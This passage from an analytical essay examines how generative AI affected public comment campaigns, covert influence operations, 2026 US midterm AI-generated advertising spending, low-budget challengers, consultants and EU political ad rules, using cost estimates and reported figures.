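Where officials count letters without checking who sent them, hired firms probably gain more than small groups. A company with money but no supporters used to find it hard to match a neighborhood group with 300 real ones, but AI can imitate that support convincingly and cheaply. If officials respond by ignoring letters, the company still has its lobbyists and lawyers, while the neighborhood group loses its main way of being heard. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible,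 and that the safeguards against them discourage people from taking part. Simple verification seems the best response for small groups, because real supporters are their one advantage over a forger.

### Covert campaigns aimed at the public

Covert influence operations, in which a government or another sponsor hides its role, also imitate independent opinion. But most address the public, so they have to win the attention that a letter to a regulator gets automatically.

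Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much LLMs could save such operations on writing. Reports about Russian operations suggested that workers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 social media posts in that time. This gives an average of about 44 cents per post. With an LLM, a worker reviews drafts instead of writing them, and has to pay attention to the bad drafts as well as the good ones:

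cost per usable post = (cost of reviewing a draft + computing) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Musser assumed that reviewing is two to ten times as fast as writing. The table uses a factor of five, so each review costs 8.8 cents, plus one cent for computing.

| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable post | Change from 44 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49 cents | +11% |
| 25% | 39 cents | −11% |
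| 50% | 20 cents | −55% |
| 75% | 13 cents | −70% |
| 100% | 10 cents | −78% |

Musser found that, averaged over the whole range of assumptions, an LLM starts to save money when about a quarter of its drafts are usable. If 75% are usable, an operation that produced 10 million posts would save more than $3 million. Nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's time, so cheaper computing hardly helps. An operator who stopped reviewing drafts altogether would pay about a cent per post, and better models make that less risky than it was in 2023.

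The analysis covers only writing. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing makes up 30% of an operation's budget, cutting the cost of writing by 70% lowers the total by 21%.

Musser also estimated how much AI companies could raise propagandists' costs by monitoring users. Good monitoring could add as much as $3.5 million over 10 million posts if propagandists had no other model and had to go back to human writers. If they could switch to a freely downloadable model that performed 90% as well, monitoring would add less than $250,000.

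Monitoring does produce a public record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that malicious users typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the company's ban on Russian accounts that promoted a self-described expert institute based in Israel.

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two more influence operations. The Iranian one placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators also used AI to write social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention.

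*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operation worked mainly in Latin America, where it tried to turn people against Ukraine and apparently also to sway politics in several countries, including Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also told their superiors, whom they had reason to impress, that they had gotten false stories into news outlets and, in one case, a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI's own investigation found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, but it did not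 measure whether people who saw the stories believed them.

The Russian operators also ran a front organization called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk reports that it recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the center published seems to have been original research by these recruits rather than AI-generated text. The operators had access to ChatGPT but still used human researchers to make the center look credible.

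## Who has adopted AI in election campaigns and who has gained

Advertising was the most visible use of AI in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns and political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of these ads, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

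Almost all of that money paid for showing the ads, not making them. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, finds AI ads through disclaimers, news reports and its staff's own viewing. The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that it then uses AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent on each ad. It counts the full amount even if AI supplied only a shot of two people shaking hands.

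| Ads found by | AI ads | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | – | – |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% |
| October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 88% |

By October, spending on AI ads averaged about $620,000 per ad. At $50 per thousand showings, that would pay for more than 12 million showings. A few heavily promoted ads may account for much of the total, but this is clearly mass advertising rather than a separate message for each voter.

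Deck's 90% figure is probably a share of the money. If it were a share of the number of ads, based on the same count, sponsors would have had to release about 200 more ads in the last three weeks, all of them Republican. The project had found only 56 new ads in the previous five weeks.

The $187 million is about 1.6% of the $12 billion that political advertisers spent in the cycle. The true share is higher because nobody can tell from watching an ad whether AI wrote the script, and only 27% of the AI ads found by October carried a disclaimer.

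### The price of airtime

The parties paid very different prices to reach viewers. American law entitles candidates to the lowest rates a broadcaster offers. Super PACs, groups that can raise unlimited sums but must operate separately from the candidate, pay market rates and tend to buy late, when airtime is most expensive. Republicans relied on them heavily. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising in the Texas Senate race between September 8 and 27, and the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, bought almost none.

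In *GOP's war for eyeballs*, Nichols and Kight (2026) give spending and estimated ad views for three Senate races in the first weeks of September. Dividing spending by views, in thousands, gives the price of a thousand views.

| Senate race | Republican spending and views | Democratic spending and views | Republican CPM | Democratic CPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $37 million, 502 million | $9.5 million, 331 million | $74 | $29 |
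| Ohio | $22 million, 406 million | $14 million, 320 million | $54 | $44 |
| North Carolina | $10.6 million, 226 million | $9 million, 245 million | $47 | $37 |

At the Democrats' price, the Republicans' views in Texas would have cost about $14 million, so the Republicans paid a premium of roughly $23 million in 17 days. If AI saved $20,000 on each of the 220 ads that the Wesleyan project had found by October, it saved $4.4 million nationwide. Senate campaigns often pay more than $20,000 for a television ad, but even a saving of $100,000 per ad would total $22 million nationwide, about the same as the Republicans' premium in Texas alone.

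Two court decisions in 2026 also affected these prices. The Supreme Court let party committees combine their money with their candidates' campaigns, which gives them access to the candidates' rates. The Republicans' Senate committee estimated that this let each dollar buy three to ten times as much exposure. The committee has a reason to be optimistic, but even a threefold increase means a two-thirds cut in price. In August, a federal appeals court overturned a rule that would have extended the discount to parties and super PACs generally, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This helped Democrats, who raise more of their money through candidates.

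By the end of September, Republicans had spent $563 million on nine competitive Senate races, 50% more than the Democrats' $375 million. But Republican ads had run about 290,000 times, 16% more than the Democrats' 250,000 (Nir 2026, *Why the GOP's spending advantage is nowhere near as big*).

### The Republican lead in AI ads

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, attributes the Republican lead to voters (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). He says campaigns are slow to adopt new tools because they worry about how their supporters will react, but Republican voters have heard Donald Trump and other leaders praise the AI industry. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology,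 a policy group, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had since made the practice seem normal.

Part of the gap between the parties may come from how researchers find the ads. A fabricated video of an opponent attracts news coverage and is easy to spot, while an ad scripted and edited with AI looks like any other. If Democrats mostly use AI in these less visible ways, the count overstates the gap. But a survey of political consultants does support a real difference, since more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

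Republicans led in AI that viewers could see, but Democrats probably led in funding new companies that make campaign tools. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), by security researcher Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, compares the two parties' technology investors. Higher Ground Labs, on the left, had invested $50 million since 2017, much of it recently in AI. Startup Caucus, a Republican counterpart, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022.

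The Republican ads often used AI to show things that never happened. Some put opponents beside unpopular Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). One of Paxton's ads showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Campaigns could already hire actors or animators to do this, but AI makes it cheaper and more realistic.

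Such ads could backfire. In a survey by the consultants' association, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Talarico answered the ad by pointing out that he had tried to ban such videos. But campaigns keep buying negative ads even though voters often say they dislike them, so the survey doesn't establish that these videos lose votes for the sponsor.

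Republicans bought most of the AI ads and spent more on advertising overall, $5.51 billion to the Democrats' $5.11 billion, but Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Many larger factors were at work, including Trump's falling approval rating, so the loss doesn't show that the AI ads failed. Republican campaigns plainly thought his approval rating mattered. According to Greenwood, Trump appeared in 48% of their broadcast ads during the primaries and in 2% during the general election.

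The AI ads were also too small a part of the advertising to decide the result. If AI made them twice as persuasive as ordinary ads, that would be worth about $168 million in extra Republican advertising, or 3% of what the party's side spent. In the simple contest model, it would raise the Republicans' chance of winning an otherwise even race from 51.9% to 52.6%.

Comparing individual races wouldn't settle the question either. Nir noted in early October that Talarico's three-point lead in the Texas polls hadn't changed since the Republican ads began running heavily. But many of those ads were made without AI, and the lead might have grown without them. Groups also spend most where they are worried, so AI ads could be most common in races that were already going badly for the party using them. To find out what AI added, a campaign would have to make the same ad once with AI and once without,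 then show each version in a random half of its television markets.

### Challengers with little money

Schneier and Sanders expected AI to make the biggest difference for people challenging incumbents in safe seats. These candidates can't afford staff and few reporters cover them, so AI could give them cheap help and attract news coverage. Their main example is Jason Palmer, a little-known businessman who used AI avatars in his campaign and beat Joe Biden in American Samoa's 2024 Democratic presidential contest.

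Palmer beat Biden by 51 votes to 40 and would have lost if six of his voters had switched to Biden. A candidate could have telephoned all 91 voters in a few days, so the win is weak evidence about races where reaching people is expensive.

Using AI won some challengers publicity, but this depended on being first. Two long-shot challengers to Representative Don Beyer got attention in October 2024 by debating an AI avatar of Beyer, who had declined to take part. Shamaine Daniels got similar coverage for using the first AI caller. In the contest models, news coverage is free exposure that mostly goes to incumbents, and for a while AI let a few challengers get some of it. Schneier and Sanders thought the effect would fade by 2026, because voters would have seen years of artificial videos from the White House.

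The gains from using AI for office work should last longer. Tech for Campaigns, a Democratic-leaning nonprofit, said that AI had cut the time it spent drafting fundraising messages by a third. At that rate, a campaign that spends 15 hours a week on such writing at $25 an hour would save $5,000 over 40 weeks. That is about 9% of a $55,000 budget but only 0.25% of a $2 million one.

A campaign of that size won a seat in Congress in 2026. *The Democrats Who Weren't Supposed to Win* (Sifry, 2026) describes LaKesha Womack, a community organizer and minister who had never run for office. She spent $55,000 through mid-October, while Tim Moore, the incumbent in her North Carolina district, spent nearly $2 million. Victoria Broderick spent $90,000 in a Tennessee district where she had lost by 40 points two years earlier. Neither Womack nor Broderick bought television ads. Sifry counts eleven Democrats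 who won supposedly Republican seats after spending less than $1 million by mid-October. A guide by Democratic strategists put the median budget of a competitive House campaign in 2024 at $5 million.

These results fit what Schneier and Sanders predicted, but a national swing against the president's party would explain them more simply. In such a year, some of the party's safe seats become winnable, and the challengers in those seats are usually people whom donors had ignored. Sifry's list also includes only winners. To learn whether small budgets had become more effective, one would need to know how many candidates spent as little and lost, and whether the winners used AI more than the losers did.

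The swing in Womack's race was also probably too large for AI to have caused it. Trump had won the district by 14 points in 2024, and Womack won by about 2 points, or 6,400 votes. That swing moved the margin by around 47,000 votes. If Womack had spent the whole $55,000 on AI conversations at $79 per persuaded voter, the optimistic figure for the Wisconsin texts, she would have won over about 700 people and moved the margin by about 1,400 votes.

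The same calculation gives a different result for Broderick. At that price, her $90,000 would have persuaded about 1,100 people, more than enough to decide a race she won by a few hundred votes. But almost anything could have decided a race that close. Broderick credits the relationships she built by continuing to campaign after her first defeat, and Sifry sees hints of long-term local organizing behind several of the other wins.

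If candidates can win without buying any ads, they did not need cheaper ones. The study of campaign content mentioned earlier is more convincing evidence that AI suits challengers, because it found that they used AI more than incumbents did. But it doesn't show that AI helped them, and a candidate with little chance of winning has less to lose by experimenting.

### Wealthy groups, consultants and sellers of airtime

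Well-funded groups might gain more from AI than challengers because they can pay for the data and testing that make cheap AI-generated text useful. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to make hundreds of versions of an ad for its clients, and this is most useful to clients who can afford to test them.

Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on the 2026 House and Senate races, more than the $3.33 billion that candidates raised, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), which draws on official filings. Twenty-five donors gave these groups at least $1.03 billion, most of it to the Republican side. In Texas, such spending got Republicans more attention, but at a higher cost per view. They spent nearly four times as much as Democrats in early September and got about 50% more views.

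None of this shows that AI made wealthy groups more powerful. They would have outspent others even without it, and published records don't show whether their data improved their ads. Incumbents have similar advantages in data and supporter lists, but so many lost in 2026 that any benefit from AI was evidently too small to protect them.

Consultants have adopted AI quickly. In the survey of political professionals, 83% used it at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier, and nearly half used it several times a day. Whether they gain depends on whether their fees fall. A consultant who charges the same fee for an ad that now takes half the time keeps the saving, but will have to pass it on if clients know how little the work costs. Many media consultants also earn a commission on the airtime they buy for a client. At a 10% commission, they would have earned up to $19 million on the AI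 ads, the same as if the ads had been made by hand.

Companies that make AI tools for campaigns face the same pressure. Quiller drafts fundraising emails, BattlegroundAI generates digital ads and DonorAtlas gathers information on donors, but a campaign can get some of this from a general chatbot for a small monthly fee. A vendor's lasting advantage is more likely to be its data or its connection to a phone network than its writing. Voice actors are among the clearest losers, since campaigns now also use AI for voiceovers.

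Television stations, streaming services and online platforms received most of the $187 million, whatever the ads did to voters. They have a limited amount of time in front of an audience, which AI can't produce. Across nine close Senate races in September, Republicans spent $233 million on broadcast ads and Democrats $121 million, but Republicans got only about 40% more rating points (each equal to 1% of a market's audience), according to Political Wire's *Republicans Are Spending More to Get Less* (2026). Republicans therefore paid almost 40% more per point, which gave the stations about $64 million in extra revenue in a single month.

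Political Wire reported that broadcast and cable's share of political advertising was about 11 points lower than in the 2022 cycle, while streaming services more than doubled their revenue. AI may have contributed a little to this shift by letting smaller campaigns make video ads for streaming, but viewers had been leaving cable for years. AI, close Senate races and the new rules on party money may all have contributed to the overall rise in spending.

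### Ads about AI

AI gave some Democrats a campaign issue rather than a campaign tool. In the last week of October, a group called Tomorrow Together launched $4 million in ads against four Republican House members in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The ads attacked them for voting in May 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, reports that polls in the four districts gave Democrats a seven-to-ten-point advantage on which party would hold AI executives accountable.

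Those polls are limited evidence because the group that bought the ads commissioned them, and because voters can trust a party more on an issue without voting on it. The attack also simplified the record, since the ban was one part of a large budget bill and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Still, most voters in all four districts said that candidates' positions on AI mattered to them. After the primaries, Democratic ads more broadly shifted from housing and immigration enforcement to data centers and corruption.

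The $4 million is about 2% of what sponsors spent on AI-generated ads, but it points to a risk that the price of a message doesn't include. A party that campaigns against the AI industry has more to lose if voters catch it using a fake video or a chatbot. Ace Parsi faced that problem in West Virginia, where he opposed new data centers while using AI to text voters. Republicans may eventually face it too, since Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63% of them opposed building data centers in their area. If Ridout is right that Republican campaigns used AI ads because their voters tolerated them, the party's lead could shrink if those voters become less tolerant.

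### Political ads in the European Union

Ads have become cheaper to make in the European Union, as elsewhere, but parties can no longer buy space on some of the largest platforms. An EU regulation that took full effect on October 10, 2025 requires political ads to carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and whether the ads were targeted. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected it directly from the person and that person explicitly agreed to its use in political advertising. The regulation bans all profiling based on sensitive traits such as ethnicity, religion or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU generally can't buy political ads there in the three months before a vote.

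These rules restrict microtargeting and hidden sponsors, so a party can still use AI to write its ads and generate video for them. But Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the rules applied, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Meta's withdrawal also covers ads on social issues, so it limits how charities and advocacy groups, as well as parties, can pay to reach people.

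Parties that already have large followings probably lost the least, because they can still reach their followers with unpaid posts. The regulation also exempts newsletters that parties send to their members and subscribers. Suppose an established party has 500,000 followers, a new one has 5,000, and each publishes one post that reaches all its followers. If each also spends $5,000 on ads at $10 per thousand showings, the new party gets 505,000 of the 1,505,000 total showings, or 34%. Without the ads, its share is 1%, and making videos for free with AI doesn't help it reach anyone else.

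In practice, platforms also show posts to people who don't follow the sender, so a new party with a popular video could do much better than this. A rich party with few followers would lose more, because it had been paying for an audience that its posts can't attract. The withdrawal therefore shifts the advantage from parties with money to parties whose posts people share, which are not necessarily the established ones. Cheap AI video lets a party try many more posts in the hope that one spreads.
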